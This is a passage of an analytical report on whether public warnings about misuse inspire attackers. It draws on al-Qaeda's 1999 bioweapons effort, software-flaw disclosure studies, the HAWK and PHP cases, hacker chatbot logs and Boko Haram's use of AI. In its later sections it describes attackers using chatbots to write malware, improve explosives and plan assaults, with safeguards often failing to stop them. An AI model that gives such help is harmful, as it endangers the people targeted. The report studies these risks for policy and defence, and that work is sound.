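In the late 1990s, American officials and writers repeatedly warned that terrorists might use biological weapons, though very few terrorists had ever tried. Like many warnings about AI misuse, these were mostly about something that had not yet happened. Unusually, there is written evidence that a terrorist leader noticed them. In April 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy in al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them".

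### The warnings of 1997 to 1999

Alarm about bioterrorism grew after 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 13 people with a nerve agent on the Tokyo subway and investigators discovered that it had also tried to make biological weapons. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat* (2005), the arms control researcher Milton Leitenberg recalls "It's not a matter of whether; just when" as the catchphrase of those years.

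By April 1997 the US government was helping some 120 cities prepare for chemical and biological attacks, according to Defense Secretary William Cohen in the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1997). That October, Richard Preston published *The Cobra Event*, a thriller in which a scientist releases an engineered virus in New York. A month later, Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on national television to illustrate his claim that so little of a biological agent could devastate Washington, which Leitenberg considers greatly exaggerated.

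President Bill Clinton read the novel *The Cobra Event* after a molecular biologist recommended it to him, according to Crowley's *Political booknotes*. He urged friends and officials to read it, and Liptak's *Pathogen induced collapse* quotes an account in which he took the deputy defense secretary aside to ask whether the plot was plausible. In April 1998 Clinton met scientists and cabinet members to discuss the threat of biological weapons. In October he approved about $51 million for a civilian stockpile of drugs and vaccines, according to Time. MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) complained that the government was about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars partly because of a novel.

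The novel's influence is easy to overstate. In a January 1999 interview with two New York Times reporters (American Presidency Project, *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad*), Clinton named *The Cobra Event*, but also the Tokyo attack, several bombings and the Soviet Union's weapons programme. The work with 120 cities had begun before the novel came out. Clinton said he wanted to raise public awareness without causing unnecessary panic. He then predicted that some group would very probably use or threaten to use a chemical or biological weapon within a few years, and said that a very small laboratory could produce enough to kill a large number of people.

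Hoaxers responded fastest. In the last three months of 1998 the FBI examined more than 20 anthrax threats, most of them in California, according to *Anthrax! Scary, Costly, Real* (1999). All the cases health officials reviewed in *Bioterrorism Alleging Use of Anthrax and Interim Guidelines for Management* (1999) were hoaxes, including letters to clinics in three states. Firehouse's *Anthrax Scares*, an article for emergency workers, blamed media coverage for encouraging copycats. This is plausible, because a hoaxer only has to mention something people have learned to fear. But nobody seems to have checked whether the hoaxes rose and fell with the coverage, and they took no skill, like the calls to airlines after *The Doomsday Flight*.

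### Al-Qaeda's programme

Zawahiri's message came to light by chance. In late 2001, the Wall Street Journal bought a computer from a looter in Kabul for $1,100, and US officials confirmed its files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. Alan Cullison, the journalist who found the computer, said it held nearly a thousand documents and that Zawahiri had been its main user (ArtsJournal, 2004).

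Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons when he wrote the message. He proposed finding a specialist, which he thought would be the fastest, safest and cheapest way to start. A programme began the next month with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. After several months he considered it "wasted effort and money". Leitenberg thinks this early work was aimed at a chemical weapon.

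Al-Qaeda recruited a Pakistani microbiologist with a doctorate for the biological work. He collected scientific literature and tried to buy supplies, but couldn't obtain a dangerous strain and was unwilling to do laboratory work himself. Al-Qaeda dropped him in 2000. His successor, a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree, spent several months of 2001 at a laboratory near Kandahar. He apparently couldn't obtain a dangerous strain either, and the American invasion ended the project that December.

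At a training camp nearby, American forces found 11 books and 21 journal articles, nearly all from the 1950s and 1960s. If al-Qaeda sought out this literature because of the warnings of the 1990s, those warnings were an attention hazard, since most of it had already been public for about 30 years or more.

Experts still disagree about how far the programme got. In 2005 a presidential commission on intelligence concluded that it had been more advanced than analysts had believed, and cited reports that al-Qaeda had obtained dangerous cultures. The commission was unsure how reliable those reports were, and Leitenberg doubts them. In *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (2025), the security consultant Sara Harmouch accepts that al-Qaeda had obtained anthrax strains. None of them argues that al-Qaeda produced a usable biological weapon.

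### What the message can and cannot prove

Zawahiri's message is better evidence of influence than most case reports about copycats. He was writing privately to a colleague, so he was not trying to impress a court or the public, and he wrote just before the programme began, so he did not have to recall his reasons years later.

Even so, he can't have meant that al-Qaeda had never thought about such weapons. According to Harmouch, the group paid $1.5 million for uranium in the 1990s, hundreds of times the budget of the 1999 programme. In 1998 bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty. Three months before the message, Clinton told interviewers that bin Laden's network had tried to get chemical weapons and might have tried to get biological ones. Leitenberg himself dates al-Qaeda's biological efforts from 1997 or 1998. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, later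 wrote that Aum's attack in Tokyo had sparked the group's interest.

The warnings therefore probably made biological weapons seem more promising to al-Qaeda than other options, rather than making it want to kill large numbers of people or introducing it to the idea of using unusual weapons. This would have changed the form of attack the group was considering without necessarily increasing the number of attacks it planned.

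Zawahiri also had a reason to mention American fears even if they had not influenced him. He was recommending a new programme to the head of al-Qaeda's military committee, and saying that the enemy already feared the weapon would help his case.

Zawahiri did not say which warnings he meant. Leitenberg believes he was referring to Cohen's television appearance, and a photograph of Cohen with the bag of sugar was reportedly found in Afghanistan. But Cohen had appeared 17 months earlier, and other officials, including Clinton, had made similar claims since. The date of the programme is known, but nobody knows when Zawahiri heard the warnings or what he had been planning before that, so the message does not establish the dated change in plans that Mohiyeddini looks for.

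The message also comes from only one organisation. Other groups may have heard the same warnings and done nothing, leaving no programme to discover. So the message shows that public warnings reached one terrorist leader and became part of his reasoning, but not how often that happens or whether al-Qaeda would have started the programme anyway.

### Whether exaggeration fed the threat

Leitenberg draws a much stronger conclusion from Zawahiri's message. In 2005 he called exaggeration "almost certainly the single greatest factor" in provoking terrorist groups' interest in biological weapons, to the extent that they had any. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (Leitenberg 2009) adds that if terrorists succeed with such a weapon, much of the blame will belong to "incessant scaremongering" in the United States. In both works, the message is the main evidence that the warnings reached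 terrorists.

Leitenberg objects to false warnings, especially the claim that biological weapons are easy to make. He argues that officials credited terrorists with abilities that only states had, and that the scenarios for training exercises skipped the difficult steps. Dark Winter, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, assumed that each patient would infect 10 other people, about three times the historical average. Some people accepted that the danger was exaggerated but argued that governments would not pay for preparation otherwise. *The Bioterror Threat*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, divides experts into "hypers" and "calibrators" and classes Leitenberg as a calibrator.

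The message supports him on this point, because Zawahiri repeated the false part of the warnings. He wrote that the enemy kept expressing concern that these weapons could be made simply, from easily available materials. An accurate warning would have mentioned that Aum had tried for about four years and failed, despite having trained scientists and hundreds of millions of dollars, and this would probably have made the project less tempting. The exaggeration may also have weakened the programme, since al-Qaeda set aside only a few thousand dollars for something that a far richer group had been unable to do.

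Aum is also the main evidence against Leitenberg's broader claim. It began its biological work in about 1990, when official warnings were just starting, and its attack was one reason they intensified. Even earlier, in 1984, the Rajneeshee cult infected people in Oregon to try to influence a local election.

Leitenberg lists four significant cases of biological terrorism or attempts at it: these two cults, al-Qaeda, and the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The FBI attributed the letters to a scientist who had by then worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory for about 20 years and would have known about anthrax without public warnings. Al-Qaeda is the only case with good evidence that public warnings played a part. Leitenberg may be right about al-Qaeda, but four cases are too few to rank the causes of terrorist interest in general.

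Alarm can also distort the record of terrorist interest that researchers must rely on. In 2003 British police searched a London flat for the poison ricin. Leitenberg writes that detailed laboratory tests found none, but an employee wrongly told the police there were traces. Two years later a United Nations group was still reporting that al-Qaeda's associates in Britain had come close to an attack. Harmouch includes the same case in her history of al-Qaeda's attempts because the police did find recipes and raw material. The suspects clearly had some interest in poisons, but the public heard about a much more advanced plot.

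### What the warnings paid for

Before 1998 the United States stocked antibiotics for its troops but not for civilians, so the new stockpile was an improvement. In 2001 somebody used anthrax against civilians. *Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax* covers one group of people exposed to the anthrax letters. Doctors found that 625 of them needed a long course of preventive antibiotics. Swabs detected the bacteria in the noses of 28 people, but none of them had developed antibodies six weeks later. The researchers think early treatment on this scale may have prevented an outbreak.

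This shows the value of being prepared, but the warnings may not deserve the credit, because doctors might have found antibiotics for several hundred people without a national stockpile. The stockpile has also had benefits beyond terrorism. In 2020 officials ordered 500 million respirator masks for it because of COVID-19, according to Time.

Some other preparations were less useful. The director of the World Trade Center said in 2001 that security advisers had told him to expect a chemical or biological attack, so he had bought protective suits and training for his staff. The government also left an obvious gap open despite years of warnings. From 1999 to 2003, the Defense Department sold surplus laboratory equipment to the public for about a tenth of its original cost, and some buyers resold it abroad.

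Most of the biodefence money came after a real attack, the anthrax letters, so the warnings of the 1990s were not solely responsible for it. By early 2009 the government had authorised $57 billion for biodefence, more than a thousand times the original budget for the stockpile. Leitenberg argues that much of it would have done more good against influenza, which kills about 36,000 Americans in an average year.

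Those warnings were worthwhile if they helped even modestly with the response in 2001 and caused nothing worse than a few hoaxes and a failed programme that cost a few thousand dollars. But al-Qaeda was also unlucky in its recruits. If it had recruited a microbiologist who had access to a dangerous strain and was willing to use it, the same warnings might have looked like a terrible mistake.

### Interest after COVID-19

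COVID-19 publicized the harm a disease can do far more widely than any official could. It killed more than a million people in the United States alone and disrupted daily life almost everywhere. If publicity about biological harm were enough to attract terrorists, the pandemic should have greatly increased their interest in biological weapons.

RAND's *Implications of the Pandemic for Terrorist Interest in Biological Weapons*, by John Parachini and Rohan Gunaratna, concludes that Islamic State and al-Qaeda are each unlikely to pursue biological weapons because of the difficulties and because they have easier alternatives, though the chance is "not zero". Righetti likewise notes no increase in either group's interest.

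Harmouch is more worried. Al-Qaeda said during the pandemic that an "invisible enemy" had pinned down armies and ruined economies. Between 2022 and 2025 it also published several texts, one of them written in September 2020, by senior figures who wanted to acquire weapons of mass destruction. But these texts discuss nuclear and chemical weapons as well as biological ones, and al-Qaeda's leaders had expressed similar ambitions since the 1990s. The texts are good evidence that al-Qaeda still has this ambition, but only weak evidence that COVID-19 strengthened it.

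The lack of a known programme is not conclusive either. Outsiders learned most of what they know about al-Qaeda's first biological programme only after American troops overran its camps. A small programme that began in 2021 could be just as well hidden, especially since, as Harmouch points out, the United States can collect much less intelligence in Afghanistan than before its troops left.

The pandemic may also have discouraged some groups from pursuing biological weapons. The virus spread to nearly every country and killed people of every religion and political view, so any group that released something similar would risk killing its own supporters. An apocalyptic cult might accept that risk, but such cults are rare, and one inspired by COVID-19 might not act for decades.

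News about COVID-19 also differed in content from the warnings of the 1990s. It showed how much damage a disease can do, but did not suggest that a terrorist could easily cause a pandemic. Zawahiri had picked up the claim that biological weapons were easy to make. Perhaps terrorists respond more to being told that a weapon is easy to make than to seeing how much harm it could do, though this is only a guess from two very different cases.

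### Why terrorists keep to familiar weapons

Most terrorists use weapons that are easy to get and that they know will work. The Global Terrorism Database lists more than 200,000 attacks between 1970 and 2019, and only 38 involved biological weapons. In 2016 a gunman with no training from any terrorist group killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando, about ten times as many as died from the anthrax letters. Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and once ruled more people than live in New York City, but its chemical weapons were crude, and it killed far more people by ordinary means.

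This preference would explain why COVID-19 had so little visible effect. It also suggests that a warning about an untested kind of attack will tempt few terrorists, even if many hear it. Publicity about a successful attack would be much more dangerous, because other groups would then know that the method works.

A few groups do experiment, however. Leitenberg observes that the most innovative terrorist groups, including Aum and al-Qaeda, sought out graduates with particular skills. These groups are also the most able to act on what they read, so a warning that persuaded even one to start a biological weapons programme could matter a great deal.

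The preference for simple weapons could also weaken if AI made difficult ones easier. Harmouch argues that AI and cheaper laboratory tools are bringing biological and chemical weapons within reach of groups that once would have needed a state's resources. Terrorists rarely invent new technology, but they often adopt it quickly once it is cheap and reliable, and some extremists already use AI for other kinds of planning.

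Al-Qaeda's Zawahiri wanted a specialist above all, and a good AI system can now do part of a specialist's job, such as finding and explaining scientific papers. But the microbiologist al-Qaeda recruited could already read the papers. He failed because he could not get a dangerous strain and would not work in the laboratory, and better advice alone would not have solved either problem. His successor, who had less training but was willing to do the work, might have gained more from AI advice, but he also lacked a strain.

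Reliability would also remain a problem. A group that follows a chatbot's instructions for a biological weapon may not find out whether the instructions were correct until the attack, whereas a gunman can test his weapon beforehand. Groups that care about reliability might therefore keep using guns and bombs for some time after AI has made the alternatives easier.

The claim that biological weapons were simple to make was false in 1999, and al-Qaeda got nothing for the money it spent on them. If AI makes the claim partly true, a group that responds to a similar warning will have a better chance of success than al-Qaeda did. Withholding the warning would also do more harm, since companies and governments would have less time to restrict the tools and materials that such a group still needs.

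## Attacks on software after flaws are made public

The evidence that public warnings influenced al-Qaeda rests mostly on a single message by one man. There is much more data on software. Researchers and companies publish tens of thousands of security flaws a year, each with a date, and attacks on computers are common enough to count before and after that date. Defenders can usually respond with a patch, a change to the program that removes the flaw, and patches are dated too. Studies can therefore measure both the attacks that follow publication and how much publication speeds up repairs.

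Security specialists have long disagreed about how to disclose software flaws. Under full disclosure, whoever finds a flaw announces it to everyone at once, even if no patch exists. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the software's maker privately and delays the announcement, usually up to a deadline, so that a patch can be ready first. Supporters of full disclosure think makers put off repairs unless the public knows about the flaw. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* gives this view some support, as it found that disclosure led makers to release patches sooner. Opponents reply that users have no defence until a patch is released.

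### Attacks before and after disclosure

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, counted attacks on 14 honeypots, computers that exist only to attract attackers. Nobody else has a reason to contact a honeypot, so almost anything that arrives is an attack. The researchers chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and looked for attempts to exploit them in nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the flaws.

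When the researchers followed the same flaws over time, publishing a flaw without a patch added an average of 0.11 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch added another 0.17. A patch can attract attacks because it gives attackers new information about the flaw, and many users are slow to install it. The first attack came an average of 16 days after the announcement if a patch was released with it, and 40 days after if there was no patch.

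Other calculations in the same paper are more favorable to patching, but less reliable. One model accounted for the time since publication and found that patching an already public flaw prevented about 31 attacks per computer per day. That can't be typical, because the average public flaw without a patch attracted only about one attack every two days. A simpler comparison found that publication added 0.74 attacks a day and that patching a public flaw removed 0.48. But the table behind those figures lists a fall of 1.96 attacks a day between two weeks in January 2003 as a rise. With the sign corrected, publication adds about 0.25 attacks a day and the effect of patching disappears. The study is reasonable evidence that publication increases attempts, but not of how much. It also counts attempts on patched computers, which would fail, the same as successful ones.

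Honeypots rarely attract zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before it is made public. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) looked for these attacks on 11 million real computers that ran Symantec's security software. They searched old download records for malicious files known to use a published flaw, looking for copies that predated the flaw's disclosure. Between 2008 and 2011, they found 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of between 2 and 100,000.

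Part of that rise comes from a change in what the researchers counted. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterwards they counted detections by antivirus software, which can usually recognise an attack only once the flaw is public. The largest multiples also start from counts close to zero. The change in counting probably couldn't explain a rise of several thousand times, but it makes the exact multiples hard to trust.

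The same study suggests that keeping flaws secret isn't safe either, because some attackers had already been using these flaws for most of a year before they became public. A secret flaw could sell for as much as $250,000, and some buyers paid in instalments that stopped if the flaw was patched. Disclosure makes a flaw worth much less to well-funded attackers, but it also makes it much easier for everyone else to get. Attackers may also hurry to use a flaw if they expect it to be disclosed. In 2011, somebody sent one malicious file to 15 organisations in the two weeks before the flaw it used became public.

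Unlike those two studies, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) compares different ways of disclosing flaws. It uses 2.4 billion alerts from the intrusion detection systems of 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a summary by Siddharth Bhattacharya. Attacks began sooner and reached more firms after full disclosure than after limited disclosure, in which the finder first told only the software's maker or security companies. But they also ended sooner, and the total number of attacks was about the same.

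In an article for the LSE Business Review, Ransbotham and Mitra suggest that attacks ended earlier because firms put defences in place sooner and attackers then moved on to other flaws. If so, full disclosure mostly changed the timing and targets of attacks rather than their number. However, flaws were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure, which weakens the comparison. People who announce flaws publicly may tend to find different flaws from people who report them privately.

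### How fast attackers move now

All these data are at least 15 years old, and attackers have become faster since. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the annual report of Google's security business Mandiant, estimates that in 2025 attackers began exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. In 2018, the average was 63 days after the patch, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, measures from the publication of the flaw instead and finds a median of 80 days. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives the time a flaw takes to enter the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to use.

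| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutscher | Average time from patch to first attack | 63 days (2018) | −7 days (2025) |
| Garrity | Median time from publication to evidence of attack | 120 days (2025) | 80 days (first half of 2026) |
| Rapid7 | Median time to enter the government catalogue | 8.5 days | 5 days |

The figures differ so much because they measure different things. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months before publication can pull Mandiant's average below zero, while VulnCheck's median includes old flaws that nobody attacked until long after publication.

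These figures are also weak evidence of how much harm publicity does. Of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list in the first half of 2026, 23 percent were under attack on or before the day of publication, and an attack that comes before publication cannot result from it. The fall in the median gap from 120 to 80 days does not prove that attackers respond faster to announcements. The number of published flaws grew by 45 percent in six months, so a larger share of the flaws available to attackers was new, which alone would shorten the typical gap. The number of flaws attacked within 31 days of publication has so far not kept up with this growth. It was about 200, close to the figures Garrity gives for 2024 (196) and 2025 (194).

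Garrity traced 1,061 published flaws to AI-assisted discovery. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3 percent, about the same share as for all flaws. He told Infosecurity Magazine that the latest models were for now more likely to help defenders than attackers. But attacks often come months after publication, and most of the flaws AI has found are not yet public. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations used its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview to secure their software. Garrity could link only 126 of these findings to published flaws, and attackers had used one of those.

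Defenders, meanwhile, have become slower to fix flaws. According to CyberScoop, a Verizon study of more than 13,000 organisations found that they fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws in the government catalogue in 2025, down from 38 percent the year before. The median time to patch a flaw completely rose from 32 to 43 days. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that keeps the catalogue, now recommends patching some of the most dangerous flaws within three days.

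### HAWK and PHP

HAWK was an experimental method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or piece of software comes from its claimed source. Its designers meant it to withstand attacks by future quantum computers, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was considering it as a standard. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that seriously weakened HAWK. A researcher posted the attack to NIST's public mailing list the same day. Another cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK the next morning, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026).

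Publication did very little harm here, because no working system depended on HAWK. Anthropic also limited what it released, and its code worked only against a smaller version of the scheme (The Hacker News, 2026). In *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK*, Wetmore (2026) argues that NIST's public review worked as it should in this case, which seems right. Secrecy would have been a poor alternative. According to Anthropic, its model Claude Mythos Preview took 60 hours and about $100,000 to find the attack, so a government or a well-funded criminal group with a similar model could have found it too, perhaps after banks and software companies had built HAWK into their products. But HAWK is an easy case, since its designers could remove the danger by abandoning it.

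PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70 percent of websites use, was a much harder case. Security researchers found two critical flaws in it with the help of AI models and reported them to its developers, who released emergency patches on 21 October 2026 (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, 2026). Word of the flaws had leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), and many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit them before sites were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

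By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). In this one case, somebody had a working attack within five days of the patch, compared with the average of 16 days that Arora and colleagues found two decades earlier. The lack of reported mass attacks is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the leak was harmless. Website owners may have patched unusually quickly because the news was so alarming, or attackers may have broken into sites that hadn't noticed. The alarm also led some sites to restrict their own services, even where no attack followed.

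### Publishing a product's threat model

In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, security specialists Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue that software makers should release their threat models, which are documents that set out what could go wrong with a product and what the makers have done about it. These documents are much broader than reports of specific flaws. They also differ from most published threat models of AI misuse, which describe how someone might use a product to harm other people, often before any defence is finished.

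Kohnfelder and Shostack's main argument for publishing threat models is that customers otherwise have to guess. A hospital choosing an infusion pump might want to know that one model sends its records only to the manufacturer, while another lets the hospital store them itself. A published threat model would show this before the hospital buys a pump. It would also show customers which dangers they must handle themselves, and let outsiders point out threats the designers had missed. Several projects already publish threat models, including Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many computers.

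*Publish your threat model!*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, describes a flaw that a researcher reported in Cursor, an AI coding tool. Cursor's developers replied that the flaw was outside their threat model and that they didn't plan to fix it. Because the threat model wasn't public, customers couldn't tell whether the developers had decided this beforehand or were making an excuse.

Critics call published threat models a roadmap for attackers, because a model that shows which dangers the maker took seriously also shows which ones the maker ignored or accepted. Kohnfelder and Shostack partly agree, warning that leaving out a real, unsolved threat gives attackers "a good hint" and that describing an inadequate defence may make it easier to exploit. But they argue that a company that is afraid to publish has probably found a weakness it should fix. Where a detail must stay secret, they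 would disclose that a defence exists without explaining how it works, much as people know that banknotes have hidden security features but not what all of them are.

This answer depends on the company being able to make the repair. Kohnfelder and Shostack acknowledge that it may not be able to when a product already on sale has to keep working with older equipment. They would still publish, so that customers know they need to upgrade, but the weakness remains until customers do. They also point out that secrecy did not protect Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz from the malicious software Stuxnet, and conclude that determined attackers work out their own plans. That is true of the most capable attackers, but Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people who could follow a plan but not devise one.

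Nobody has tested whether publishing threat models leads to more attacks or better products, and Kohnfelder and Shostack present their article as a statement of position. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act may provide some evidence. From late 2027, it will require the technical documentation for many products to include a risk assessment. Kohnfelder and Shostack consider this close to a duty to publish, but the provision they cite does not itself say the documentation must be public, and Shostack expects companies' lawyers to read the requirement more narrowly.

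### Whether a fix can arrive in time

The case for disclosing flaws depends on defenders using the information before attackers have done much with it. Suppose a few attackers are secretly using a flaw to break into 10 computers a week, and would continue for 45 weeks if nobody disclosed it, roughly the average that Bilge and Dumitras found. They would break into 450 computers. Now suppose disclosure raises the number to 1,000 a week until everyone installs a patch. If patching takes three days, attackers break into about 430 computers, so disclosure does slightly more good than harm. If it takes 43 days, they break into about 6,100.

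Secret attackers often choose their targets carefully, so each of their break-ins may do more damage. If each did ten times as much, disclosure would still be worthwhile with a delay of about four weeks. Reporting the flaw privately to the software's maker improves the result in either case, because the delay starts only when the patch is ready.

Among AI risks, a weakness in a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers comes closest to meeting this condition. The developer can change the chatbot for every user at once, without waiting 43 days for thousands of organisations to act. But the fix may be incomplete, because blocking one kind of request may leave the underlying ability in place for others to reach in another way. Models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) are free to download are much harder to fix. The developer can improve the next version but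 cannot change the copies people already have, so a published weakness may stay useful to attackers for as long as anyone uses that model.

Fraud with artificial voices is different because the defence is largely public awareness. The potential victims include everyone with a telephone, so a company cannot warn them privately. Publicity may give some criminals the idea, but without it their targets won't know to hang up and call back on a number they trust. A general warning is the closest equivalent to a patch for this kind of misuse, and it needs no technical detail.

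Defenders only need to act before attackers do, so a general warning about biological misuse could help even if the response is slow. A law on screening orders for synthetic DNA may take years, and a vaccine may never come, but someone who needs a year of laboratory work leaves much more time for a response than someone who can attack a website within five days. If a warning persuaded DNA sellers to screen their orders within six months, the screening could start in time, even though a software maker would consider six months far too long. Publishing detailed instructions is riskier, because a working method for making a dangerous virus could remain useful for decades, whereas a software flaw loses most of its value once people have installed the patch.

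The software studies are also a poor guide to whether a warning would create new attackers. Thousands of people try to break into computers every day, so a newly published flaw mostly gives them another way in, and the total number of attacks may barely change, as Mitra and Ransbotham found. Attempts to start an epidemic are so rare that one more would be a large increase, and the records of 960 firms could not have shown such an effect.

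Coordinated disclosure is also easier when it is clear who should be told. The researchers who found the PHP flaws could report them to one group of developers, and word still got out. A warning about biological misuse might have to reach AI companies, DNA sellers, laboratories and several governments, most of which could fix only part of the problem. A warning is harder to keep private when more people need it, though few of them would need the technical details.

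## What records of AI misuse show about where attackers get ideas

Software records show when attackers began to exploit a flaw, but rarely why they chose it. People who misuse AI chatbots leave more evidence, because they type out what they want and the software often stores their requests with a date. Plenty of evidence now shows that criminals and terrorists use AI, but very little shows that publicity about AI misuse led them to do so. Most investigators have tried to find out what attackers did rather than what they had read beforehand.

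### Hackers' logs, company reports and criminal forums

Talos, Cisco's threat intelligence group, has studied logs of the prompts hackers typed to AI systems. The hackers had accidentally exposed the files online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026). Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, sorts their activity into writing malicious software, scaling up criminal campaigns, and looking for software flaws. Novices made working but limited tools, while skilled hackers built sophisticated ones.

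Prompt logs are good evidence of what hackers intended, because hackers write the prompts as they work and not for a court or a researcher. But the logs start only once a hacker has something to ask. One of the hackers Talos studied used AI to build a chatbot for cheating cryptocurrency owners, and his request would look the same whether he thought of the scam himself, heard about it from a friend or read about it in the news. Talos's main findings cover what the hackers built and how often safeguards failed to stop them, so they show how hackers used AI but not what influenced them. The sample also leaves out hackers who were careful enough not to expose their files, and they may well read more security news.

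AI companies' reports have a similar gap. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, compared malicious activity on Anthropic's systems with a standard list of attackers' techniques, which does not record where attackers got their ideas. The analysis covered 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026, and 67 percent of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

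These reports suggest that publicity could have influenced attackers' use of AI more than their choice of crime. Google found that state-backed groups used AI in late 2025 to do technical research, choose targets and write deceptive emails, but it had not seen them gain any breakthrough capability. The security company Sophos (2026) found that AI mostly sped up familiar attacks, with little evidence of new types. People who already stole data for a living did not need to get the idea from a news story, but they could have learned from one that AI would help. That would fit Surette's finding that the media mostly influence how offenders commit crimes.

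The clearest evidence that attackers use published material concerns technical reports. Security companies publish detailed accounts of attacks to help others defend against them, and attackers now give these accounts to AI systems to help them write malware, according to ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*. The security company Trend Micro has suggested that the industry consider including less technical detail. In Bostrom's terms, this is a data hazard, and AI has made it worse by helping readers who could not have turned a report into working code themselves. But most such reports describe ordinary malware, so they give attackers a method to copy rather than the idea of misusing AI.

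On 29 December 2022, a member of a hacking forum wrote that he was using ChatGPT to recreate malware described in research publications, the security company Check Point reported the following month. On 19 December, Check Point had itself publicised a demonstration of ChatGPT writing malicious code, and two days later another forum member posted a script that he said OpenAI's software had helped him finish. The timing is weak evidence of imitation, because OpenAI had released ChatGPT on 30 November and hackers would have been trying it out in December whatever Check Point published. Neither member mentioned the demonstration as inspiration in his post.

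There is also some evidence from criminal forums that publicity did not create much demand. In 2023, when stories about criminal chatbots were common, Sophos researchers looked at four of these forums and found fewer than 100 posts about AI on two of them, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency. Many members were sceptical. Forum posts are an incomplete record, though, because someone with a profitable new method has good reason to keep it secret.

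### How AI reached Boko Haram

The best record of how an armed group took up AI is a study of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram, published in July 2026 by Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge. She held 57 interviews with 27 former members of its two main factions. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the former members described using chatbots to identify captured weapons, improve explosives, plan attacks and afterwards review what had gone wrong.

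Unlike the Talos logs, these interviews describe how people learned to use the tools. Former members said that foreign operatives linked to Islamic State came to their camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders. One session brought together about 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. The trainers supplied laptops and set up accounts, and contacts abroad later helped with problems. Juelich told the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, that both factions created special units to use AI, so the interest went beyond a few commanders. She thinks the knowledge spread through the same channels that groups had long used to share weapons skills and drone tactics.

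So the fighters' immediate source was other jihadists, but nobody has established where the trainers got the idea. They may have tried a chatbot and found it useful, or read one of the many articles warning that terrorists would use chatbots. If publicity influenced even a few trainers, it could have indirectly influenced hundreds of fighters who never saw an article and would truthfully have named the trainers as their source.

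One tactic has a clearer origin. *Boko Haram Used AI Chatbots, Movies To Refine Attack Tactics, Report Says* (Ndagi, 2026) reports that a defensive trench had stopped an assault on a military base. A former commander told Juelich that the fighters had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film. They asked a chatbot how to do something similar, had mechanics modify their motorcycles, and rehearsed before attacking again. The fighters got the idea from the film and the method from AI. They were already at war and needed to cross the trench, so the film changed how they attacked, not whether they did.

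A chatbot can do some of the checking that screenwriters skip, so it could turn an impractical scene into a workable plan, but it could also make mistakes. The podcast *How Terrorist Groups are Using Artificial Intelligence* (Byman, Bacon and Juelich, 2026) discusses accounts of members of terrorist groups who died while experimenting with explosives after apparently following AI instructions, though it is unclear whether the instructions or the members were at fault.

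In the same podcast, Tricia Bacon, a terrorism researcher at American University, says the Somali jihadist group al-Shabaab seems to be behind Boko Haram in using AI, though she does not know everything it is doing. American air strikes have made phones and the internet dangerous for al-Shabaab, and the group is busy learning to use drones. Leaders of both groups could have followed the same international news about AI, so publicity alone cannot explain why Boko Haram adopted it so much faster. Trainers and local conditions probably mattered more.

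Juelich's evidence is also limited because former fighters were recalling events from up to three years earlier, and some may have preferred to credit outsiders. Juelich does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI enabled otherwise impossible attacks.

### Attackers who acted alone

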